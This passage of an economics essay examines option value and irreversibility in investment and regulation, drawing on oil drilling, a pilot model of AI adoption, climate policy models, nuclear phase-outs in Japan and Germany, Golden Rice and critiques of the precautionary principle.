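The 2015 paper concludes that quasi-option value has only limited use in applied work. Traeger views it more favorably. He thinks the real-option value is the most straightforward guide to a decision, since a firm should wait whenever it is positive, but that the other two quantities are more informative about the trade-off. Traeger has the stronger argument. The firm should wait because the real-option value is $173, but it also needs to know that the news is worth $227 and the delay costs $55, because one of these figures may change without the other. If the price announcement slipped by a year, for example, the firm would have to pay for a second year of delay to get the same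 news.

### Evidence from oil wells and the laboratory

For a long time, the evidence on whether firms follow these rules was mostly anecdotal. Pindyck mentions oil companies in the mid-1980s, when the price of oil fell and future prices became less certain. The companies paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing them. This fits the theory, in which greater volatility makes the right to drill more valuable and drilling less attractive. But the lower oil price alone is enough to explain why they spent less on development.

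Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, separated the two influences using data on oil drilling in Texas. An oil well is close to an ideal case because a firm can't recover the cost of drilling and the price of oil is public. Investors also trade options on future oil, and the prices they pay depend on how much they expect the oil price to move, so Kellogg used these prices to measure expected volatility. He then built a model of a firm that chooses when to drill, and compared the best response to expected volatility in the model with the response in the data.

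When expected price volatility rose, firms cut back on drilling by about as much as the theory recommends. Kellogg found that a firm that ignored such changes would have lost an economically significant amount. Expected volatility taken from option prices explained drilling better than volatility calculated from past prices, which suggests that firms were looking ahead, as the theory requires.

Kellogg tested how firms responded to changes in volatility. His study is good evidence that they wait longer when there is more to learn, but weaker evidence that they apply the right multiple of cost in the first place. He also limited the study to fields with a single operator. In a shared field, a firm might hurry to pump the oil before its neighbors, or wait to see the results of its neighbors' wells, and either motive would make the findings harder to interpret. Oil companies also have the unusual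 advantages of drilling many wells and being able to read the market's forecast of uncertainty in the prices of traded options.

Oprea, Friedman and Anderson tested the threshold in a laboratory experiment, *Learning to Wait* (2009). Each subject watched the value of an investment opportunity move randomly on a computer screen and chose when to pay a fixed cost to take it. The opportunity could vanish at any moment, so waiting risked losing it. The researchers varied the settings so that the best threshold was only slightly above the cost for some subjects and far above it for others.

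Subjects invested on average at close to the right value when the best premium over cost was low, but too early when it was medium or high. As predicted, the groups that should have waited longer did so, and by the final block of 20 rounds the groups' thresholds had moved close to the best ones.

So people can learn to wait with enough practice in a game whose rules stay the same. A company that builds one factory in a decade gets no such practice, and neither does a government deciding about a forest. If the early rounds of the game better predict such decisions, the usual error is to commit too soon, and the error is largest when waiting is most valuable.

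### A pilot as a third choice

So far the firm has had two choices in the first period, to commit or to wait. In practice, many firms try something small first. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) includes this third choice in its model of a firm adopting artificial intelligence.

The firm's yearly surplus from AI is its own capability multiplied by the quality of the AI available. Capability covers things such as usable data, trained staff and a way to check the system's output. AI is at quality 1 today and will be better next period, though nobody knows by how much. The firm has three choices:

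- It can deploy now, at a sunk cost of 2. It then earns a surplus in both periods, but its installed system captures only a fraction ρ of the later improvement in AI. A system whose parts are easy to replace has a high ρ.
- It can wait, see how good AI becomes, and deploy next period if that is profitable.
- It can pay 0.12 for a pilot, which earns nothing but raises its capability from 0.8 to 1.2. Next period it sees how good AI has become and decides whether to deploy.

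A firm that has waited without running a pilot will deploy only if AI reaches quality 2.5, because 0.8 × 2.5 just covers the cost of 2. After a pilot, a quality of 1.67 is enough. The pilot is better than waiting if it costs less than the expected gain from the capability it adds.

When the expected quality is 1.8 and ρ is 0.2, deploying is worth −0.098, waiting 0.014 and the pilot 0.117, so the pilot would be worth running at any cost up to about 0.22. If ρ is 0.8 instead, deploying is worth 0.358 and the firm should deploy immediately.

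Faster expected progress can make committing now less attractive relative to running a pilot. If ρ stays at 0.2 and expected quality rises to 2.4, the value of deploying now increases only to 0.016, while the value of the pilot rises to 0.726. This is because a firm that has prepared without committing gets all of the improvement, while a rigid system captures little of it. Greater uncertainty about AI's future quality also favors waiting and piloting, but it leaves the expected value of deploying now unchanged, as it does for the factory.

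A pilot in Tewari's model reveals nothing, unlike the exploratory oil wells that Fisher and Hanemann described. The firm knows in advance exactly how much capability it will gain, and news about AI arrives whether or not it runs a pilot. Tewari acknowledges that real pilots also show whether a use of AI works at all. Including this would give firms another reason to run pilots, and would bring the model closer to the question of how much land to develop to learn what development is worth.

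Tewari's numbers are illustrative and do not come from any firm's accounts. He works for an investment firm that specializes in AI, and he discloses that its holdings may be affected. Some of his assumptions also favor particular options. A firm that deploys late has only one period to recover the full cost, which makes both the pilot and waiting less attractive. A replaceable design is free in the model, which favors deploying now, although Tewari notes that such designs can be slower and more expensive.

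These doubts don't undermine the condition for a worthwhile pilot, because it doesn't depend on the particular numbers. The firm has to be able to use what it learns from the pilot in the later decision. Tewari's example of a failure is a polished demonstration built around one model's current interface. If the firm would have to start again with the next model, the pilot has hardly raised its capability, and the firm has paid for a pilot only to end up where it would have been if it had waited.

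## Cutting greenhouse gases: when both choices are hard to undo

A government deciding how fast to cut greenhouse gas emissions faces the wild-land problem and the factory problem at once. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so a government that allows high emissions and later learns that warming is very harmful can't take the gas back. But cutting emissions means spending money to replace power plants and machinery, and nobody can recover that money if the government later learns that warming is mild.

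In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) calls these the sunk benefits and sunk costs of acting now. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out the value of flexibility on both sides. Omitting it makes early action look too good on the cost side and too bad on the benefit side.

### Which limit is likely to matter

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied the conflict between permanent damage from emissions and sunk investment in pollution control. A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less today, in case the damage proves permanent, or invest less in pollution control, in case the equipment proves useless. According to Pindyck, Kolstad found that faster learning means lower emissions now if none of the cost of cutting them is sunk. If some of it is sunk, faster learning can raise or lower emissions.

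An irreversible step is a problem only if somebody may later want to reverse it. After bad news about the climate, society can respond by emitting less. Being unable to remove gas from the air is a constraint only if society would want to emit less than zero, which Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, consider unlikely but possible. Likewise, a government that has built too many wind farms can respond to good news by building no more for a while. It is constrained only if it already has more than it wants to keep.

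*Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003) gives a rule that compares two sums. The first is the option value of avoiding emissions plus the cost of adjusting later if the first cuts are too small. The second is the option value of avoiding investment plus the cost of adjusting if those cuts are too large. The government should act early if the first sum is larger. Adjustment costs belong in both sums because delay can also waste equipment. A coal plant built while the government waits is a sunk investment that a later government may have to close early.

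### When to pay for the cut

Pindyck's model shows how strong the case for waiting can be. A pollutant builds up in the air and decays at 2 percent a year. Each ton in the air now does $20 of damage a year, a figure that has no trend but moves unpredictably, with a volatility of 20 percent. The government can permanently end emissions of 300,000 tons a year at a sunk cost of $2 billion. The discount rate is 4 percent.

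With discounting and decay, the damage from a ton emitted today has a present value of 20/(0.04 + 0.02), or $333. Preventing one ton of emissions every year forever is worth 333/0.04, or $8,333, so ending all emissions is worth $2.5 billion. The net present value is $0.5 billion, so under the standard rule the government should act, as it should whenever yearly damage is above $16 a ton.

Pindyck finds that cutting emissions should wait until damage reaches $32. At $20, the option to cut later is worth $0.78 billion, more than the $0.5 billion gained by cutting now. The required multiple of two is the same as for a factory with a volatility of 20 percent and a payout rate of 4 percent.

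The pollutant's long life doesn't change this multiple. If the gas never decayed, the standard threshold would fall from $16 to $10.67 and Pindyck's from $32 to $21.33, which is still twice as high. Longer-lasting damage is a reason to cut sooner, but ordinary discounting already accounts for it, as it did for the marsh. Permanence adds no further option value here because damage is proportional to the stock of gas, so the gas already in the air doesn't affect the benefit of later cuts.

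In all of Pindyck's versions, greater uncertainty leads the government to wait longer. He explains that adopting the policy commits society to the cost of a whole future path of lower emissions, while waiting a month adds only one month's emissions. He concedes that treating the whole cost as sunk may be extreme. If firms could cheaply return to their old methods after good news, the government would have less reason to wait.

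Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, use a similar model in which the stock of pollution changes unpredictably. They find that if this uncertainty is large enough, the government should cut emissions immediately. Pindyck also tried random changes in the stock, but still found that they favor delay. In his model, the shocks are equally large whatever the stock, so cutting emissions doesn't reduce them. In Saphores and Carr's model, the shocks grow with the stock, and damage rises more than proportionally with it. Cutting emissions therefore makes the future less uncertain, which is worth more when uncertainty is large.

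### Epstein's condition

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gives a more general test of whether better information should raise or lower a choice made today. A planner chooses an amount x₁ now, receives a signal about an unknown quantity z, and then chooses x₂. After the signal, she gives each possible value zᵢ a probability ξᵢ. The best she can then expect is

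J(x₁, ξ) = max over x₂ of Σᵢ ξᵢ U(x₁, x₂, zᵢ),

where ξ is the full list of probabilities and U is her total benefit. Let J₁ be the marginal value of the first choice, meaning how much J rises when x₁ rises slightly. Epstein's theorem has three parts:

- If J₁ is concave in ξ, so that its graph never bends upward, better information lowers the best x₁ or leaves it unchanged.
- If J₁ is convex in ξ, better information raises the best x₁ or leaves it unchanged.
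- If J₁ is neither, better information can move the best x₁ either way, depending on the signal.

The proof uses the same property of convex functions that makes quasi-option value non-negative. The planner's best x₁ makes the average of J₁ over all possible signals zero. A more informative signal moves her later beliefs further apart, toward certainty, without changing their average, and this cannot lower the average of a convex function. If J₁ is convex, the average marginal value at her old x₁ is then zero or higher, so she should choose at least as much as before.

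In one of Epstein's examples, a planner can pave farmland for highways now or later, but can't restore it. Let x₁ be the farmland she leaves unpaved now. To add some numbers, suppose another hectare of farmland next period will be worth 6 more than a highway if food is scarce, and 4 less if it isn't. If the probability of scarcity is p, keeping the hectare as farmland gains 10p − 4 on average. When this is negative, she can pave the hectare next period, so leaving it unpaved now gains nothing. The marginal value of x₁ next period is therefore the larger of 0 and 10p − 4, which is convex in p.

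At even odds, the hectare is worth 1 if she will learn nothing more, and ½ × 6, or 3, if she will learn for certain whether food is scarce. She should leave more farmland unpaved in the second case, so the irreversibility effect holds here even though she can pave any amount she likes.

### Why a simple warming model fails the test

The climate case is harder to analyse because today's emissions cause later damage as well as limiting later choices. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither the concave nor the convex version of Epstein's sufficient conditions.

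Society emits gas in two periods, and all of it stays in the air. In the second period, the marginal benefit of emissions is 10 minus the amount emitted in that period. The marginal harm is z times the total stock, where z is an unknown damage rate. Suppose 5 units is the best amount to emit in the first period if nobody will learn z.

If society learns that z is 1, it will emit another 2.5 units, which makes the marginal benefit and marginal harm both 7.5. If it learns that z is 3, it would like to remove 1.25 units. Since it can't, it emits nothing, and the marginal harm is 3 × 5, or 15. The table shows the average harm from one more unit emitted today, for two pairs of equally likely damage rates.

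| Possible damage rates | Harm without learning | Average harm with learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 1 or 3 | 10 | 11.25 |

With the milder rates, learning makes today's emissions less harmful on average. If the news is bad, society will emit less later, so today's gas will be part of a smaller stock. Society should therefore emit more now than if it expected no news. With the more severe rates, society can't cut later emissions enough after bad news, so learning is a reason to emit less now. The marginal value of emitting today is convex in beliefs over the milder rates, but concave around the point where later emissions reach zero.

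To find out which case is more realistic, Ulph and Ulph added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to Maddison's empirical model of global warming. In their working paper, they report that for most parameter values, society should cut emissions less now if it expects better information about damages than if it doesn't.

This is a comparison between two levels of cuts, and it doesn't imply that the right level is zero. It also depends on the damages in Maddison's model, since worse damages would make society more likely to want negative emissions. But Ulph and Ulph's analysis favored waiting even though, as Saphores and Carr point out, it left out sunk investment in equipment, which would have given society a further reason to wait.

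### Prudence and risk aversion

Gollier and colleagues asked when scientific progress justifies earlier prevention, as one reading of the precautionary principle might suggest. In their model, people consume a possibly toxic good over two periods. The damage is proportional to their total consumption, and research between the periods reveals something about how toxic the good is.

Getting better information later has two opposite effects. People can adapt their later consumption to the findings, so they have less need to cut back now. But this adaptation also makes their later exposure depend on the findings, so the future is riskier from today's perspective, and people may want to cut back now to prepare for that risk.

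The balance depends on the utility function v, which measures how much people value each level of consumption. Absolute risk aversion, −v″/v′, measures how much people dislike risk. Prudence, −v‴/v″, measures how strongly a riskier future makes them save. Gollier and colleagues find that scientific progress leads to earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion.

Economists often assume constant relative risk aversion, where a single number γ describes the dislike of risks that are a given share of consumption. Someone facing an even chance of consuming 50 or 150 would accept a certain 93 instead if γ is 0.5, 87 if it is 1, and 75 if it is 2. With this kind of utility, v′ = c^(−γ), where c is consumption. Differentiating again gives

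- absolute risk aversion = γ/c
- prudence = (γ + 1)/c.

Prudence is more than twice risk aversion when γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. At γ = 0.5, prudence is 1.5/c and twice risk aversion is 1/c, so the condition holds. At γ = 2, the figures are 3/c and 4/c, so it fails. People who are quite averse to risk, with γ above 1, should therefore take less precaution now when they expect to learn more.

Gollier and colleagues call their conditions "quite restrictive but plausible". They also find that the comparison is much the same whether or not emissions are irreversible. In their model, the result depends mainly on people's attitudes to a risky future, and irreversibility is an additional influence. Gollier and Treich similarly judge that the advice to keep options open has a "weak economic basis", because other effects can outweigh it.

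### A reply in defense of the irreversibility effect

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the effect holds more widely than these results suggest. They point out that Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so its failure doesn't prove the opposite. Because Gollier and colleagues use Epstein's theorem, Narain and colleagues conclude that learning may still favor early prevention when prudence is less than twice risk aversion.

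This is a good reply when the marginal value is neither convex nor concave, as in the warming example. It is much weaker against the result for γ. Narain and colleagues themselves report that the marginal value in that model is convex when γ is above 1. Epstein's theorem then guarantees that better information will not reduce current consumption of the harmful good, so the irreversibility effect can't reappear in that case.

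Epstein described a firm that orders machines before it learns the price of its product and hires workers afterward. Better information can make the firm order more machines or fewer, which seems to contradict the irreversibility effect. In their other argument, Narain and colleagues measure flexibility by the range of output the firm can still choose. Having fewer machines leaves a wider range if workers can easily replace them; otherwise, having more does. They show that in both cases, better information moves the firm toward the more flexible choice. The effect therefore holds for the firm, but this doesn't settle whether a government should cut emissions now, because low emissions and low investment each keep a different option open.

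Narain and colleagues accept that the effect fails in another of Epstein's examples, about a saver who will learn the return on her later savings. If γ is above 1, the prospect of learning makes her save less now. In standard models, γ measures both dislike of risk and unwillingness to move consumption from one period to another. Narain and colleagues separated the two in simulations and found that the unwillingness to move consumption causes the failure. They regard the case as special, because analysts usually just add up discounted benefits over time.

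That is a reasonable way to value a marsh or a tract of forest, which hardly changes what society as a whole can consume. It is less reasonable for climate policy if warming could make whole generations much poorer. The decision then depends heavily on how willing people are to give up consumption now for later generations.

### Cutting emissions in order to learn

In all these models, information arrives whatever society does. In *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, van Wijnbergen and Willems (2014) argue that cutting emissions can itself produce information. They address people who are unsure whether greenhouse gases or natural factors such as solar activity cause global warming, and who often want to wait for an answer before paying for cuts.

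Van Wijnbergen and Willems model the change in temperature from one period to the next as α + βc + ε, where α is a natural trend, c is emissions, β is the effect of emissions on temperature, and ε is the random influence of weather. In the model, either emissions cause the warming and α is zero, or nature causes it and β is zero. If emissions stay near the level where both explanations predict the same warming, more years of data won't show which is right.

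Suppose both explanations predict warming of 0.2 degrees a decade at current emissions. If emissions were halved, the first would predict 0.1 degrees and the second would still predict 0.2. Raising emissions by half would be just as informative, since the predictions would be 0.3 and 0.2. But if emissions proved to be the cause, the extra gas would already be in the air, and nobody could take it back. After a cut, society could still raise emissions if they turned out to be harmless.

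This is learning by doing, but here it favors protection, whereas for offshore oil it favored drilling. Van Wijnbergen and Willems show that someone unsure whether emissions cause warming may even have reason to want deeper cuts than someone convinced that they do, because only the unsure person gains from the experiment.

However, because of the weather, the experiment would need about 15 years of data to identify the cause of warming. It also would not help a government that already accepts that emissions cause warming and wants to know how much damage to expect. Van Wijnbergen and Willems concede that it is hard to learn exactly how temperature responds to emissions, even from large changes, so they leave that question out of their model. Their argument rebuts one excuse for delay, but it is little help to most governments in deciding how much to cut.

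### Learning, tipping points and the carbon price

Recent numerical work focuses more on tipping points, thresholds beyond which the climate may change in ways that later cuts can't reverse. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) relates the choice between waiting and acting early to how fast people learn and how fast the climate changes. Waiting can be best if people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but early action is worth extra cost if people learn slowly and a tipping point may come soon. The paper cites later work by Pindyck and a study by Cai and Lontzek for the view that, under realistic assumptions, the irreversibility of emissions usually dominates and supports introducing a carbon tax soon.

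That view conflicts with Ulph and Ulph's simulation. Tipping points could explain some of the difference because, like the severe damage rates in the table, they make it more likely that society will be unable to respond adequately to bad news.

Tipping points also raise the social cost of carbon, which is the monetary value of the damage from one more ton of emissions. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* includes an exercise that compares a model with an irreversible tipping risk to one with smooth damages. The model with tipping risk is expected to give a higher social cost and earlier cuts, especially if the threshold is at a low temperature. But the higher social cost may only reflect greater expected damage, which an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would also count.

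*Using Machine Learning to Compute Constrained Optimal Carbon Tax Rules* (2025) computes a carbon tax that depends on cumulative emissions, carbon intensity and how close the climate is to a tipping point. The tax rises as the tipping point gets nearer, so the government can respond to events without designing a new policy each time. Changing today's tax because of what people expect to learn is a different adjustment. To measure it in dollars per ton, an economist would have to run the same model with and without the expected information, keep the tipping risk the same in both, and compare the first-year taxes.

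## Nuclear power and genetically modified crops: what precaution cost

Governments close reactors and keep new crops off the market to avoid permanent harms, such as contaminated land or engineered genes spreading to wild plants. These precautions also cause losses, several of which economists have measured. The losses include deaths, which are as permanent as the harms the governments were trying to prevent.

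### Japan's idle reactors

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. By May 2012, Japan had stopped all its reactors and was burning more imported fossil fuel instead, which made electricity more expensive. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi reported that prices rose most in the regions that had relied most on nuclear power, by as much as 38 percent. They used these regional differences to estimate how much people cut their electricity use and how many more died in very cold weather as a result.

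Neidell and colleagues estimated that stopping the reactors contributed to at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which hold 28 percent of Japan's population. The evacuation around the plant had led to 1,232 deaths. They concluded that stopping the reactors had contributed to more deaths than the accident.

Their figure covers only deaths from higher prices, not any from the extra air pollution. But Japan was also urging people to save electricity after the accident, which makes the effect of prices harder to isolate. The comparison with the accident is a poor test of the policy, because the meltdowns could no longer be prevented when Japan stopped its reactors. The 1,280 deaths have to be weighed against the benefit of stopping them, which was a lower chance of another accident.

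### Germany's phase-out

Germany had 17 reactors in 2011. It closed eight of them within months of the Fukushima accident and two more by 2017. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimates what these closures cost. It uses a machine-learning model, trained on hourly data about power plants, demand, weather and fuel prices, to predict how much electricity each plant would produce each hour with and without the closures.

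According to the model, the closures removed 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced more than half of it, and most of the rest came from imports and gas. The working paper puts the cost at about $12.2 billion a year:

| Effect of the phase-out | Cost per year (billions of 2017 dollars, rounded) |
|---|---|
| More expensive generation and imports | 1.6 |
| Climate damage, at $50 per ton of carbon dioxide | 1.8 |
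| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Lower accident risk and less nuclear waste | −0.2 |

Most of the total comes from about 1,100 extra deaths a year, each valued at $7.9 million. This "value of a statistical life" is an estimate of what people would collectively pay to prevent one death. With a value of $3 million, the total falls to $6.4 billion. The number of deaths is uncertain too. When Jarvis and colleagues used readings from pollution monitors near the plants instead of reported emissions, the cost of the deaths came to $4.3 billion, about half as much. The estimate to use is the one in the version published in 2022, which gives a range of €3 to €8 billion a year for the whole phase-out.

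The cost also depends on what would have happened without the phase-out. If the phase-out led Germany to build more wind and solar power, the working paper's total falls to $10.4 billion. The cost of closing the same reactors would have been much lower in a country with little coal.

None of these corrections comes close to making the phase-out worthwhile. Jarvis and colleagues calculated how likely an accident would have to be for the policy to break even. They assumed that it closed the reactors ten years early and put its cost at about $250 billion over the 21 years from 2011 to 2032. The highest estimate of the Fukushima accident's cost is about $750 billion, so Germany's reactors would need a one-in-three chance of causing an accident that large in those 21 years. If the phase-out cost €3 billion a year, the lowest published figure, the chance would still have to be roughly one in ten.

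One cited estimate gives even odds of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of the world's reactors. If they were as risky as the average, the chance of such an accident there over 21 years was at most about 1 percent. At that probability, an accident would have to cost $25 trillion, several times Germany's annual output, to justify spending $250 billion on avoiding it.

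### Golden Rice in India

The human body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A. Rice plants make beta-carotene in their leaves but not in their grain, and Golden Rice carries two added genes that make the grain produce it too. Lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Researchers had a prototype in 1999 and expected the first commercial varieties by 2002, but a decade later no country had introduced the rice.

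Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, asked what the Indian government would have had to believe for this delay to make sense. In their model, which builds on Arrow and Fisher, the government knows the benefits of the rice but suspects that the rice also has an irreversible cost. It will learn whether this cost is real at an unknown future date. They found that the suspected cost had to be at least $199 million a year, for about a decade, to explain the delay. They also estimated that India lost 1.4 million years of life in that time.

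A stripped-down version of the model shows when waiting for such news is worthwhile. Let B be the yearly benefit of the crop, G the yearly cost if the harm is real, p the probability that it is real, and r the discount rate. News arrives with a chance of h per year, so the average wait is 1/h years. Approving the crop now is worth

(B − pG)/r.

If the government waits, it will approve the crop only if the harm turns out not to be real. Because of the delay, each dollar gained then is worth only h/(h + r) today, on average. Waiting is therefore worth

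(1 − p) × h/(h + r) × B/r.

Waiting is better if G is larger than B by at least the multiple

[1 − (1 − p)h/(h + r)]/p.

At a discount rate of 4 percent, the multiples are as follows.

| Average wait for news | If the harm has a 50% chance of being real | If it has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.04 | 1.35 |
| 10 years | 1.29 | 3.57 |
| 50 years | 1.67 | 7.00 |
| No news ever | 2.00 | 10.00 |

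The last row is the ordinary rule, under which the government approves the crop unless the expected harm exceeds the benefit. When the government expects news, a smaller harm is enough to justify waiting. This effect is quasi-option value, and it weakens quickly as the wait for news gets longer. A government that expects news next year should delay a crop with a one-in-ten chance of doing harm if the harm would be at least 1.35 times the benefit. If the news will take ten years, the harm has to be more than three and a half times the benefit.

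Some of the harm from delay is also irreversible. Wesseler and Zilberman distinguish benefits that can still come later, such as curing infections, from those that cannot. Approving Golden Rice a year later would not restore the sight of a child who went blind during the wait.

Wesseler and Zilberman infer the $199 million by assuming that the rice would have been available in 2002 and that suspected costs explain the whole delay, so the figure doesn't measure what any Indian official believed. Critics, including the anthropologist Glenn Stone, objected that the rice still wasn't ready for farmers. Wesseler and Zilberman replied in *Golden Rice* (2016) that experienced breeders had expected it by that date, and that regulation had slowed the breeding itself. Because regulators assess each insertion of genes separately and each assessment is expensive, developers crossed a single insertion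 into local varieties instead of trying several in parallel.

This answers only part of the objection. Regulation probably did slow the breeding, but that doesn't show that the rice would otherwise have been ready in 2002. Any years that breeders would have needed anyway should be subtracted from the delay attributed to regulation. The estimate of 1.4 million years of life also depends on how many farmers would have planted the rice and how many families would have eaten it, and nobody has observed either in India.

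The critics also argued that vitamin A deficiency has other remedies, such as supplements and better diets. Wesseler and Zilberman accept that Golden Rice would be unnecessary if these were affordable everywhere, but point out that the deficiency persists in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa although the remedies have been available for years. An earlier study of India estimated that Golden Rice would save a year of healthy life for between $3 and $19, much less than the alternatives cost. Golden Rice would still have been cheap for the health benefits it brought if it had arrived several years later than Wesseler and Zilberman assumed and reached fewer people.

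### The largest irreversible cost worth accepting

Often nobody knows how much irreversible harm a crop might cause, so Wesseler calculates how large the harm could be before approving the crop stopped being worthwhile. *The Maximum Incremental Social Tolerable Irreversible Costs (MISTICs) and other Benefits* (Wesseler, Scatasta and Nillesen, 2007) does this for Bt maize, which produces its own insecticide, and herbicide-tolerant maize in the European Union, where several governments had blocked new approvals in the late 1990s.

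The calculation separates three amounts:

- W is the reversible net benefit, mainly higher farm profits, which ends if farmers stop planting the crop.
- R is the irreversible benefit, such as damage avoided because farmers spray less and burn less fuel.
- I is the irreversible cost, such as engineered genes spreading to other plants.

Since the regulator can approve the crop later, W has to exceed the net irreversible cost by the same multiple as for a factory, b/(b − 1). The condition for approval is therefore

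W > b/(b − 1) × (I − R).

Solving for I gives the largest irreversible cost that society should tolerate:

I* = W ÷ [b/(b − 1)] + R.

For Bt maize in France, W is about €62 million a year and R is about €240,000. If the multiple is 1.7, a value that Wesseler and colleagues use as an illustration, France should tolerate an irreversible cost of up to about €37 million a year. That is a large sum for maize growers but only about 60 cents per person in France, which Wesseler and colleagues recognize as a problem for decision-makers. If the average citizen would pay a euro a year to avoid the risk, the irreversible cost would exceed this limit, even though farmers would gain from the maize.

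Demont, Wesseler and Tollens, in *Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops*, found a similar pattern for herbicide-tolerant sugar beet. The tolerable environmental cost ranges from €50 to €212 a year per hectare planted, depending on the country. Demont and colleagues doubt that the real cost is that high. Spread over all EU households, however, the tolerable cost is only about €1 a year per household.

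The multiple is the weakest part of the calculation. Wesseler and colleagues estimate it from past changes in the profits of growing maize. It comes to about 5.5 in the Netherlands, but this reflects how much Dutch farm profits have varied, not doubts about ecology. In this model, a regulator who waits learns whether maize is becoming more profitable, but not whether its genes will spread. The threshold is still useful for asking how bad the harm would have to be to justify waiting, but the multiple, which accounts for the value of waiting, has little to do with the reason the governments gave for it.

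The other inputs are also rough. The estimate of Bt maize's yield advantage comes from field trials at one French site. Wesseler and his coauthors assume that farmers will eventually plant it on 30 percent of the maize area, and they use a discount rate of 10.5 percent, far above the rates in most environmental studies.

### Sunstein's criticism

Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, and his examples include nuclear power and genetically modified food. A government that has to prevent any harm that might occur can't allow nuclear power, because a reactor might melt down. But it can't close the reactors either, because the coal that replaces them will kill people. It faces the same problem if it bans a genetically modified crop that could prevent malnutrition.

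According to Sunstein, people think the principle gives clear advice because they notice only some of the risks. A vivid accident comes to mind more easily than a slight rise in everyone's chance of dying from lung disease. This is consistent with public opinion in Germany, where 81 percent of residents supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) suggests that one reason for this support is that a nuclear accident is highly visible, while deaths from air pollution are hard to trace to a particular power plant.

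In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in some sense, because time runs in only one direction. Someone who plays tennis all afternoon can never spend that afternoon working. Whether a loss counts as irreversible also depends on how people describe it. If a builder cuts down a row of oaks, those trees are gone forever, but the town can have another row of oaks in eighty years and shade from an awning next week. Irreversibility also matters only if the loss is serious, since permanence alone doesn't justify much effort to avoid a trivial loss.

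These are good objections to a rule triggered by irreversibility, such as the Rio wording on "serious or irreversible damage". They are much weaker against quasi-option value, which depends on the size of the loss. If keeping the oaks could never be worth more than a few dollars, the quasi-option value of sparing them is at most a few dollars. To calculate it, the analyst must also say what people would lose, which determines whether an awning is a substitute.

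Sunstein proposed replacing the strong precautionary principle with two narrower ones. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators should pay for flexibility when a loss would be irreversible and they expect to know more later. They should pay at most the option value, so this is essentially the economists' rule in a form that lawyers can use. He adds that precautions can be irreversible too, and that regulators have to count irreversibility on both sides.

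Under his Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators facing very large harms should give special attention to the worst outcomes, even unlikely ones. If nobody can assign probabilities, they may choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. But they should still look for the cheapest effective precaution and check that it does not create a catastrophic risk of its own. Germany's phase-out would be hard to justify under this principle, because rough estimates of accident frequency were available and the phase-out was causing about a thousand deaths a year, by the working paper's estimate.

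### Restricted versions of the principle

Several philosophers think a precautionary principle can survive Sunstein's criticism if it applies in fewer cases. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner limits it to the conditions John Rawls set for using maximin: decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept some possible outcomes of the other options. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, not merely imagined.

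Under these conditions, the principle no longer forbids everything, but it also doesn't support either precaution here. Indian parents would be unlikely to say that they cared little about whether their child could see.

Daniel Steel answers Sunstein more directly in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He requires a precaution to be consistent, so the version of the principle used to justify it must not also count against it. Among the precautions that pass, he prefers the cheapest. Suppose Germany adopts a version that forbids any activity with a 1 percent chance of serious harm. It would forbid the reactors but also burning more coal, so replacing the reactors with coal fails the test. Replacing them with wind farms might pass. Steel's approach can therefore guide a choice where the strong principle cannot, although somebody still has to decide how much evidence and how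 much harm are enough to justify a precaution.

Gollier and Treich read the precautionary principle as a claim that the prospect of learning more is a reason to do more now. As with greenhouse gases, this holds only under certain conditions, so the principle can't be a general presumption in favor of bans. Precaution is also provisional on their reading, because a government that justifies a measure by the prospect of learning more has to change the measure when it does learn more.

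Learning may be very slow, however. In *Acting in the Darkness* (revised 2026), Louise Guillouet and David Martimort look for foundations for the precautionary principle when the effects of a society's actions accumulate and may carry it past an unknown tipping point. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50 percent chance that society has already passed the point, and that disaster then has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that society has passed the point is still 45 percent. Experience alone will not show in time whether it has, so the case for restraint has to rest on the danger of adding to the accumulated effects.

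This is a serious defense of early caution, but it fits genetically modified crops better than nuclear power. Closing a reactor ends most of its accident risk, and decades of operation around the world provide some evidence of how often accidents happen. Genes that spread unnoticed through wild plants are closer to what Guillouet and Martimort have in mind. Even there, the danger would have to outweigh the crop's benefits in the meantime, which are large for Golden Rice.

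### Whether quasi-option value is to blame

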